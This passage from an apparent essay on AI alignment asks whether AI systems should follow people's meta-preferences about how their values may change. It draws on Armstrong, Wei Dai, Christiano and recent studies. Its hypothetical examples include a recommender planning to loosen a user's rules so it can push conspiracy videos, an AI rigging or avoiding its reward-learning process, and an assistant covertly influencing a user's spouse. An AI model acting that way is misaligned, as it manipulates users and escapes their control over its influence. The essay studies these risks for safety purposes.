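|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Stories in praise of open-mindedness | Don't change my political beliefs | 0 each |
| 6 | First conspiracy video | Show me anything, I can judge for myself | −100 |
| 7 onwards | More conspiracy videos | Show me anything, I can judge for myself | 100 each |

Over eight steps, this plan earns 100 points, while leaving Bob alone earns 80. Over twenty steps, it earns 1,300, compared with 200. Without the rule, the AI would gain by converting him even if it planned only three steps ahead, so the rule only means it has to plan further ahead. A search for the highest total will find this plan even if the AI has no wish to deceive Bob.

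The stories arguably broke Bob's rule, because they eventually changed his political beliefs. That reading is reasonable, but it judges the whole plan by the rule he had at the start, even after he has dropped it. In comments on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Wei Dai asked whether an AI that keeps its user in control should answer to the original user or the current one. He warned that an AI that answers to the current user has a moving target, which it can manipulate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had proposed building AI systems around this kind of control, accepted this but still chose the current user.

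### "If an argument convinces me, I want to believe it"

Many people would find Bob's rule too strict and add an exception for convincing arguments. This exception is sensible among friends but riskier with an AI that can choose from a great many arguments.

Suppose any one bad argument for a conclusion has a 1 percent chance of convincing a particular woman. If a friend makes one, she will probably see through it. An AI could draft 500 and predict her response to each. If the arguments succeed or fail independently, there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least one would convince her, and the AI could choose that one. Her being convinced would then be poor evidence that the argument is sound.

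Armstrong's synthesis includes conditional preferences like hers only if a small amount of information can trigger them. He also suggests giving them more weight when they fit a consistent story about who the person is or wants to be. The limit on information rules out a campaign lasting months, but it might not rule out the 500 arguments, since each could be a single paragraph. The weighting would favour a scientist's lifelong habit of following the evidence over a sudden wish to be swayed on one subject, but it gives less protection if the AI has also influenced the person's story about herself. Restricting how the AI selects arguments might protect her more, for example by banning it from choosing them by their predicted effect on her.

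Christiano thinks users can catch a manipulative AI by asking what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants them to value something, they can tell it to stop. If it hides its purpose, further questions may expose the lies. Armstrong objects that a truthful answer can also mislead. An AI that is steering what someone puts in their will could truthfully say that it is helping them write the will to the best of their abilities.

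Wei Dai describes how an AI with no hidden purpose could lead a man to a mistaken value. The AI honestly believes that he ought to value something, offers to go through the arguments on both sides, and answers all his questions truthfully. But it overrates certain kinds of argument and, by trying to be clear, makes them very persuasive. Christiano accepts that this could happen, and points out that people also risk moral error when they reflect alone. Wei Dai wants an AI to be at least as good at moral philosophy as it is at persuasion, even if it still makes some moral mistakes. This seems a fair requirement for any AI that people consult about their values.

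### A principal who drops her own limits

A person's meta-preferences can also go wrong without any persuasion from the AI. Suppose the founder of a small company tells her AI to refuse any request to silence her critics, and to warn her if she grows too fond of being obeyed. Ten years later, the AI has helped make her one of the most powerful people in her country, and nobody around her disagrees with her any more. If she then calmly tells it to delete both instructions, an AI that follows her current meta-preferences will delete them.

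Wei Dai calls cases like this *human safety problems*, because they are the human counterparts of faults that researchers expect in AI systems. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. Human values also developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and he suspects that they are reliable only in a small range of situations. An AI that faithfully serves people could take them outside that range by giving them power faster than they can develop morally, or by inventing far more addictive entertainment. Even a sincere attempt to find out what someone likes most could turn into a search for whatever makes their judgment fail.

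Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks the analogy is weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is too unfamiliar for their intuitions to be reliable. Wei Dai agrees that people can use reasoning and gut feeling to check each other. But sometimes both are wrong in the same direction, and he doubts that this check would hold up against a powerful AI searching for weaknesses. The founder's reasons and feelings may both favour dropping the limits. Neither researcher has measurements to support his view, so it is hard to say how quickly a person's judgment gets worse in unfamiliar conditions.

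Wei Dai also expects some people to use their AI systems to deliberately corrupt other people's values. An attacker can easily check whether the target now behaves as the attacker intended. Defending is harder because nobody has a reliable test for telling manipulation from useful discussion.

### Evidence from experiments and real conversations

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Participants also discussed four other acts with a control chatbot, which avoided moral questions. Forty-seven of them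 returned about two weeks later.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Control chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant. There is better evidence that the effect lasted. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. This drift could explain the effect, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled it out.

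They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it just as much.

Other influence seems to fade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked with one of three commercial language models, which acted as a thinking partner and didn't argue for any conclusion. Their stated priorities shifted towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the study's scale compared with a control group, but the difference was close to zero by the last phase. Influence may last longer when the chatbot argues for a conclusion, but the two experiments also measured different things, so this comparison is only suggestive.

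*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the full paper on Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One risk it measures is *value judgment distortion potential*, which arises when users hand their moral judgments over to the AI. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations showed this in a severe form. In some, Claude confidently labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users almost always asked for such verdicts and rarely pushed back.

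Sharma and colleagues found no conversation from that week in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably become inauthentic. But their method detects this only if the user shows signs of it, such as regret, in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed thoroughly would not regret the change, so the method would be least likely to detect the most thorough corruption.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was lower where there were signs that the distortion had actually happened, as expected, since those signs often include regret. A company that trained a model only on users' ratings might therefore reward it for taking over their moral judgments. In a separate test on 360 artificial prompts,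 the researchers selected answers using a model like those companies use to score responses in training. This neither reduced nor substantially increased the rate of disempowering answers.

Both studies are about object-level judgments, such as whether favouring a relative is wrong or whether a boyfriend is behaving badly. Neither measured how people want their own values to change. Experiments that measure these preferences before and after people talk to an AI are hard to find.

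The closest study to a test of whether AI can corrupt meta-preferences may be *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), in which people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Among those who had personal conversations, the share who preferred an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent. It rose from 24.9 to 34.4 percent among people who could discuss anything, and hardly changed among those who kept to impersonal topics. A preference for confiding in an AI isn't a meta-preference, but it gives the AI more chances to influence someone. In a direct test, researchers would ask people which kinds of influence they accept, have a chatbot argue for looser limits, and ask them again several months later.

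### Writing the limits down first

Bob could record his meta-preferences before he starts using the AI, and the AI could judge all its plans by that record. The AI would then gain nothing by making him more permissive. A record would also stop the founder's AI from deleting her instructions merely because she now wants it to.

Some evidence suggests that people continue to endorse the preferences they once stated. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By September 2025, the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 percent, yet 92 percent agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences. However, agreeing with one's own words is easier than independently writing the same thing again. A statement about how a chatbot should behave also might not cover how it is allowed to change its user.

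The main drawback is lock-in. A record made last year would keep the woman's assistant helping her to obey her husband. Armstrong gives a harder case. An ageing billionaire wants his valet to help him write his will as he would have written it in his prime, but he underestimates how senile he is and is seriously mistaken about what he was like when he was younger. A record from his prime would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't show why his younger self should decide who inherits.

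Recording people's views before they have any exposure to AI is also getting harder. By 2025, only 2.1 percent of the people in *PRISM-X* had never used a language model. Most people could now record their views only before they start using a particular system.

### Giving the AI nothing to gain

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AI systems that learn what to maximise while they act. It compares such a system to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. A career in banking would earn the child 10 points by a banker's standards, while one in medicine would earn 1 point by a doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. The child would do so even if asking her lowered the score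 by a point under either goal, since 9 is still more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the AI's actions can change, on average, which goal it will learn. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts outside the AI's control, as when both parents would give the same answer. An AI can still manipulate an unriggable process. For example, suppose an AI is rewarded for winning at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the AI can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it is rewarded for a white win is still one half, so it hasn't rigged the process, but it now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier.

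An AI can also gain by not asking. In one simulation, the AI knows that both parents would say "doctor". It avoids them, so its goal stays officially undecided, and it takes the money. By the standard the mother would have given, it scores −0.1, while an AI with an uninfluenceable goal scores 0.9. Similarly, a recommender that expects Bob to forbid its most profitable videos could do better by never asking him.

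An example with an envelope illustrates the researchers' remedy. If people tell an AI to maximise the goal that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the goal. If they tell it to maximise whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. The remedy is to tell it to maximise the goal the envelope *would have* contained in an hour had nobody switched the AI on, so it has nothing to gain by changing the contents.

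For Bob, this means following the meta-preferences he would have now if the AI had never existed. He can still outgrow his old rules without the AI's help, so this locks him in less than a fixed record would. It could also help with the founder, who might never have become so powerful without her AI.

But the AI would have to ignore any improvement it had helped to bring about. If its honest explanation convinced Bob that his rule was too strict, the AI would still have to apply the rule. Estimating what he would have wanted without the AI's influence also gets harder over time, because people who live closely with AI systems will be influenced by them in many ways, as *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out.

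The method also requires designers to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Bob therefore couldn't tell the AI that it had misunderstood what he would have wanted, although most people would insist on being able to. Like Farquhar and colleagues' method, this one doesn't stop the AI from changing Bob by accident.

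### Waiting before acting

An AI could tighten its limits as soon as someone asks but wait before loosening them. This would protect people from moods and from influence that fades, like the shift reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, but a two-week wait would have done little about the changes Teng and colleagues measured.

If the stories changed Bob permanently, a wait of 30 steps would barely help him. The AI would leave him alone for those steps, score what it would have scored anyway, and then convert him. It would need to plan 38 steps ahead instead of 8. A wait is more useful if the AI can't bring up the subject during it and has to show Bob what it had shown him before he changed his mind.

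The AI could also avoid taking irreversible actions based on a recent change in the person. This limits the damage but doesn't undo the change, and converted Bob won't ask for his old limits back. Christiano expects a well-designed AI to be cautious about irreversible commitments, as people are. Wei Dai doubts that caution about values will work out well if everything else is developing very fast. Waiting also has a downside for people with good reasons to change their limits. For example, a woman who has finally decided to let a therapy chatbot challenge her beliefs may need its help that evening.

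### A higher rule, or another person

Bob could block the plan in the table by adding a second rule that forbids the AI to change his views about being changed. But the AI could first weaken his attachment to the second rule, and a third rule would only add another step to the AI's plan. He could prevent this with a rule that covers itself, such as "no AI may change any of my rules about influence, including this one", but then no AI could help him think about whether his rules make sense, even if he asked.

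A meta-preference also doesn't help if the AI misunderstands it. Wei Dai worries that small errors about how someone wants to change could compound, since an AI that follows the user's current preferences has no way to return to their earlier values.

Bob could add a check that doesn't depend on his own judgment by requiring his sister's agreement before any limit is loosened. If the AI has a 20 percent chance of persuading each of them, and the chances are independent, it has a 4 percent chance of persuading both. The chances won't be independent if the same AI also recommends her videos. A board or a court could provide the same kind of check for the founder. This suits her case well because power hasn't changed the board members or judges in the way it has changed her, provided that she didn't appoint them all herself.

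The person doing the checking may have a stake in the answer. A husband should not decide whether his wife may stop wanting to obey him, and the boy who wants to dance would not get his parents' approval. It would be safer to let people choose their own checker and to limit the check to what the AI may do to them. The wife could then change her mind about obedience without anybody's permission, but her AI would need the checker's agreement before using hidden persuasion on her.

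### Are ordinary preferences any safer?

An AI that serves only what Bob wants at each moment has reason to convert him if it plans three steps ahead. If it must also follow his latest meta-preferences, it has no reason to convert him until it plans eight steps ahead. This is a small improvement, and an AI that plans far enough ahead still has reason to convert him.

In some ways, corrupted meta-preferences are worse than corrupted ordinary preferences. By loosening one rule, the AI can become free to change every taste and belief that the rule protected. The change may also be harder to notice. Bob's family would probably notice a sudden enthusiasm for conspiracy videos, but a new tolerance for influence might not affect his behavior until something takes advantage of it, and by then he would already have given the AI permission to influence him.

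However, meta-preferences are easier to protect than ordinary preferences. It would be absurd for an AI to wait a month, or check with another person, before accepting that someone's taste in food has changed. But most people rarely need to loosen their limits on manipulation in a hurry, so keeping a record, waiting and checking with someone else would inconvenience them much less. Meta-preferences look like a safer target than ordinary preferences if they have these protections. Otherwise, they are at best slightly safer, and only against an AI that doesn't plan far ahead.

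These protections all assume that the person's meta-preferences were sound when the AI first learned them. Christiano suspects that shifts in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries have caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI will. If he is right, some of the meta-preferences people want to protect from AI already result from influence they never agreed to.

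## Do meta-preferences say enough to guide an AI?

Even sound meta-preferences may give an AI too little guidance. Ruth talks to an AI companion most evenings. She has told it that she wants to become more generous and stay open to argument, and that she doesn't want it to manipulate her. The table shows how much these wishes help the companion make six decisions about influencing her.

| The companion could | Become more generous | Stay open to argument | Don't manipulate me | Result |
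|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct her false belief that the food bank spends most of its money on salaries | For | For | No bearing | Settled: do it |
| Invent a hungry child so that she donates | For | No bearing | Against | Settled: don't |
| Encourage her to lend her brother money for a third time | Unclear | No bearing | No bearing | Open |
| Mention the food bank on Friday, when it predicts she will donate, and not on Monday, when it predicts she won't | For | No bearing | Unclear | Open |
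| Show her a powerful essay arguing that people owe strangers nothing | Against | For | No bearing | Conflict |
| Encourage her to spend fewer evenings with it and more with friends | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing | Open |

Even the case of the invented child requires some interpretation, because the lie might make Ruth more generous, which she wants. But she has ruled out becoming generous that way, and the companion can respect both wishes by looking for another way.

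With her brother, the difficulty is that "generous" could mean lending to him again, forgiving the first two loans, or keeping the money for strangers who need it more. Ruth may not have decided which she means, but the companion can ask her.

She has probably never imagined the choice between Friday and Monday, because none of her friends can predict which evening she will say yes. If the companion is ever going to mention the food bank, it has to pick an evening, and it knows what each choice will do. It could pick at random, which would stop it from aiming at her weaker moments, but she might prefer a companion that helps her give.

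Ruth wants to become more generous and to stay open to argument, and these wishes conflict if the essay would convince her to be less generous. The companion then needs to know how much generosity she would give up to stay open to argument. It also doesn't know how to weigh her meta-preferences against her ordinary ones. Ruth loves her yearly trip to Portugal, and becoming more generous could mean shortening it by a day or giving it up.

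None of her three wishes is about friendship, faith, politics or sleep. The companion will influence some of these anyway, because someone with good company at home every night has less reason to go out.

Ruth may also be wrong when she says she wants to stay open to argument. *Conditional meta preferences* gives the example of someone who would want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but would want to drop it if most of their friends did. If Ruth is like this, a companion that offers her arguments follows her description of herself rather than the way she wants to change her mind.

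### Learning how a person does philosophy

Ruth might say that she wants to work out for herself what generosity requires. The companion would then have to learn how she thinks as well as what she wants. Wei Dai raised this problem in comments on an early sketch of Armstrong's theory of human values, using the example of William MacAskill, a moral philosopher who tries to discover his values by doing philosophy. Wei Dai argued that correctly extracting MacAskill's meta-preferences seems equivalent to learning from him how to do philosophy, and he thinks machine learning is poorly suited to that.

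Armstrong replied that an AI could simulate MacAskill until he was satisfied with an account of good philosophy, or look for a description that he would accept. But Armstrong expected his own system to produce something more modest, a result whose point MacAskill could see, although some of its features were arbitrary and it didn't fit together as he would like. Armstrong considers that adequate, and it may be for someone who only wants a tolerable answer. But MacAskill wants the answer that his reasoning would lead to.

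Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, arguing that AI can plausibly mimic whatever lets people know things about philosophy. In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith also expects advanced AI systems to become capable of philosophy. He worries more about whether they will be inclined to reason in ways that people would endorse. He adds that different people might endorse different ways of extending their concepts, so designers still have to choose whose philosophy an AI should learn.

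Wei Dai also objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences, though he would worry less if Armstrong's method were used on someone like MacAskill. If there is one true morality, people whose meta-preferences lead them to different values can't all be right. Somebody would then have to overrule some people's ways of reasoning, which Armstrong's method doesn't do. Wei Dai saw a small hope that philosophers would find a method that seemed clearly right to most of them, as mathematicians and scientists have. Another commenter doubted that anybody would know when they had found it.

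Armstrong answered that he would give more weight to ordinary preferences where meta-preferences are terrible. This would help someone whose feelings are kinder than their principles. But somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible, and how strongly a person holds them doesn't settle that. Armstrong also acknowledged that he still had to deal with meta-preferences that are confident but ignorant.

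Preferences based on ignorance are easier to deal with than cruel ones. *being wrong in ethics* considers a believer who longs to praise God in heaven, and assumes for the example that God doesn't exist. It splits the wish into parts, such as humility, ecstasy and gratitude. The AI can drop the gratitude if the believer feels it only towards God, because it then rests on a mistake, but can keep it if they are also grateful to parents and teachers. The believer has also overlooked how much they would have to change, since no living person would enjoy singing praises for more than a few hours.

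The same method could help when someone wants to stop enjoying pop music because they believe it damages the brain. An AI could drop the wish but keep the concern for health behind it. However, the AI has to be right about the facts, and the believer would say that the AI is wrong. The method also can't remove a preference that survives correction, because the preference is then no longer a mistake, however much other people dislike it. For example, the post's author wished for a world where people spontaneously help each other, assuming that this would work as efficiently as markets do. The author noticed the error and still mildly wanted such a world.

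### How much precision does an AI need?

Armstrong generally answers such worries by arguing that avoiding disaster takes far less precision than satisfying someone perfectly. Suppose an AI concludes that relationships cause pain and ends all meaningful contact between people. Almost nobody would endorse total loneliness. He reasons that if this is clear to us, it will be clear to a very intelligent AI, so even a poor approximation of someone's utility function should rule out such an outcome.

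A commenter objected that the AI's intelligence can't help if a separate procedure has already produced the utility function. Armstrong replied that the AI itself would estimate what the ideal procedure would produce. This answers the objection only if designers have defined the ideal procedure well and the AI aims to follow it.

Carlsmith agrees that many disasters are easy to recognise. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to see that people don't want it to kill everyone or lie about its motives. But he thinks manipulation is harder to recognise. He would count AI systems systematically manipulating people as an existential catastrophe, yet people poorly understand where manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly qualifies, for example, but it is less clear whether emotional rhetoric does.

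An advanced AI could predict people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser, so it would constantly face choices like the one between Friday and Monday. Carlsmith points out that it couldn't always ask, because the situation might be too complicated to explain, there might be no time, or the AI might know that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no. Armstrong's reply therefore works for the invented child but not for the Friday appeal. This gap is serious because any of Ruth's other wishes could be the result of manipulation.

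His reply also depends on how a person's values combine. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* suggests that an AI with only a few of our values might get us almost everything we want if values add up, but not if they multiply. Suppose we score a life from 0 to 10 for comfort, health and friendship, and each score starts at 5. An AI that doesn't value friendship raises comfort and health to 10 and lets friendship fall to 0. The sum of the scores rises from 15 to 20, but their product falls from 125 to 0.

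Armstrong thinks people would find some losses terrible whatever they got in return. For example, they would still hate a totalitarian takeover if it made everyone richer. On this view, values combine more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added up, so leaving out one value could be enough to cause a disaster. His synthesis can prevent such trades between the values it includes, but he accepts that it might leave out something important.

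### When the wishes themselves are bad

Armstrong's method corrects mistakes but not malice. He writes in the agenda that a bigoted, selfish or evil person will get a bigoted, selfish or evil utility function. For example, a father might like his children to fear him and want to lose the pity he sometimes feels for them, without having any false beliefs about what he is doing to them. An AI that served him faithfully would help him lose that pity. Giving more weight to his ordinary preferences wouldn't help the children much, because he enjoys frightening them.

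Other wishes mainly harm the person who has them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton cite the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Suppose a girl lives in a town where only boys may go to school. She has stopped wanting to go, and she hopes she never wants to again, because wanting it made her miserable. Her meta-preference is sensible in her circumstances, and more information wouldn't change it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences formed this way are no better informed than the ones they replace, so an AI can't treat the change as learning.

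An AI could ask the girl whether she would like to want schooling if the school admitted girls. If she says yes, her wish was a way of coping, and the AI should be careful not to entrench it. If she says no, her answer doesn't show whether she has a real conviction or has heard all her life that school isn't for her.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, describe a similar problem across whole societies. They cite a survey in which 54 percent of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. In their view, preferences for favouritism are rational adaptations to bad institutions, and an AI that adopted them would help preserve those institutions. But using a connection isn't good evidence of liking the system. A woman can ask her cousin to speed up her passport and still hate doing it. An AI that also learned her meta-preferences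 would be less likely to conclude that she approves of favouritism.

Another difficult case is a man who tells his AI never to let him lose his faith. If he means it shouldn't try to talk him out of his religion, it can easily agree. If he means it should hide sceptical books and his daughter's letters, he is asking it to decide what reaches him for the rest of his life. Unlike someone who blocks a distracting app for a month and can reconsider afterwards, he wants help making sure he never reconsiders. The AI could reasonably neither challenge his faith nor guard it, but it would then be refusing a clear and sincere meta-preference.

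### Norms for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI with standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than with preferences of any kind. A general-purpose assistant would aim to meet the standards of a good assistant. It wouldn't claim to be certain what someone wants, and it would help them make an informed decision about a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best. It would let their values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It might also dissuade an angry person from hurting somebody, and refuse to help them do it.

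Such standards could fill some of the gaps in Ruth's wishes. If companions had to avoid crowding out their users' friends, Ruth's would encourage her to go out even though she has never mentioned it. A philosophy tutor should probably show her the essay, but a charity's fundraising assistant has no such duty. Her companion also couldn't loosen a standard by persuading her to loosen it. And an AI bound by such standards could refuse to help the father become crueller.

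The standards, however, would need the same missing definitions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a good assistant helps values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but people would still have to agree whether the Friday appeal is one of them. The people negotiating the standards may also have bad values. If the men of the girl's town decide how an AI tutor should treat her, it may teach her to be content at home. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that can be justified to everyone they affect, which would include her. Kazeev and Phan are less confident, and warn that negotiation between people with bad values can end up endorsing those values.

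Where people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they *would* agree on. This avoids endless negotiation, but it requires choosing idealised versions of people, who may not agree either. They also argue that disagreement matters less when an AI has little effect on anyone but its user, since each person can then use an AI that suits them. Much of what Ruth's companion does has little effect on anyone else, so role norms still leave many decisions to her own wishes. These norms seem more useful as defaults and limits than as a replacement for her meta-preferences.

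Developers would also have to keep updating the negotiated norms, because these can go out of date while the AI is still in use, just as a snapshot of someone's preferences can.

### A minimum for every AI

Kazeev and Phan want a fixed minimum that nobody's preferences can override. Their AI aims for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but it must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't help within these constraints, it refuses. Beyond this minimum, it adapts to people's own values, such as how far they expect to rely on their families in old age.

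Each of these minimum requirements can be judged by a standard other than people's approval. For example, researchers can compare an AI's forecasts with what happens, or its stated confidence with the probabilities it calculated internally. This makes the requirements easier to check than a vague duty to be good.

The floor forbids some lies that a person might want. A runner may train harder for a marathon if her coach exaggerates her chances, but Kazeev and Phan would not let an AI exaggerate them. They argue that an AI judged only by results would learn to deceive people for their own good. That is a strong reason for the rule, although following it means overruling a runner who has knowingly asked for exaggeration.

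Honesty doesn't solve the problem of the Friday appeal, since the companion can choose a favorable moment without lying. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty forbids misleading omissions that an AI makes to win approval, but the companion may have left out nothing important.

The floor may also allow the prejudices that Kazeev and Phan most want to exclude. They point out that majorities in many countries reject same-sex relationships, and they don't want AI systems to adopt this view. But they also say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark. Under their test, an AI may adapt to a value if no benchmark shows one side to be correct and the AI can remain accurate, competent, honest and lawful. An AI could apparently pass this test and still adapt to a good deal of prejudice. A rule requiring equal treatment would prevent that, but it would be a moral commitment rather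 than a measurement.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that there is currently no list of values that even experts in ethics, law and medicine would all accept. This objection is stronger against a complete moral code than against a short list of minimum rules, because people who disagree about most moral questions may still agree that an AI shouldn't lie to them. But each rule that designers add to protect someone like the girl gives more people a reason to reject the list.

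### When one person's change affects another

Ruth's husband, Tom, wants to become less anxious about money. His own AI assistant is helping him, and so far he has felt calmer only when savings have grown. If Ruth becomes someone who gives away £300 a month from their joint account, he will worry more. Each wish is about the person's own character, but fulfilling either one makes the other harder to fulfil.

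Armstrong's agenda doesn't settle how to combine different people's utility functions. He mentions adding them, and suggests first removing preferences for other people to do badly. For example, a man's wish that his ex-wife never get over him would be left out. Tom's wish isn't spiteful, so it would count. Suppose the couple score three possibilities as follows.

| | Ruth | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
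| **Ruth gives £300 a month** | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| **Ruth gives nothing** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Ruth volunteers two evenings a week** | 6 | 7 | 13 |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that comparing people's scores requires a further moral argument. In this example a rough comparison is enough, because volunteering has the highest total as long as one of Ruth's points is worth between 0.25 and 3 of Tom's.

Other couples have no such compromise. If Ruth wanted to become a nun and Tom wanted to grow into a better husband to her, a partial vow wouldn't help either of them. In a different context, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people whose interests are at stake could have a veto, as copyright holders might over an AI that copies their work. Tom could fairly have a veto over large gifts from the joint account, but a veto over Ruth's character would let him require her to stay the person he married.

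Tom's assistant could also try to calm him by changing Ruth. It might suggest that he leave articles about poverty in old age where she will read them, on evenings when it predicts she will be worried. Ruth has told only her own companion that she doesn't want to be manipulated, and Tom's assistant is not designed to serve her. To protect her, both assistants would need to follow a rule against covertly influencing anyone, including people they don't work for.
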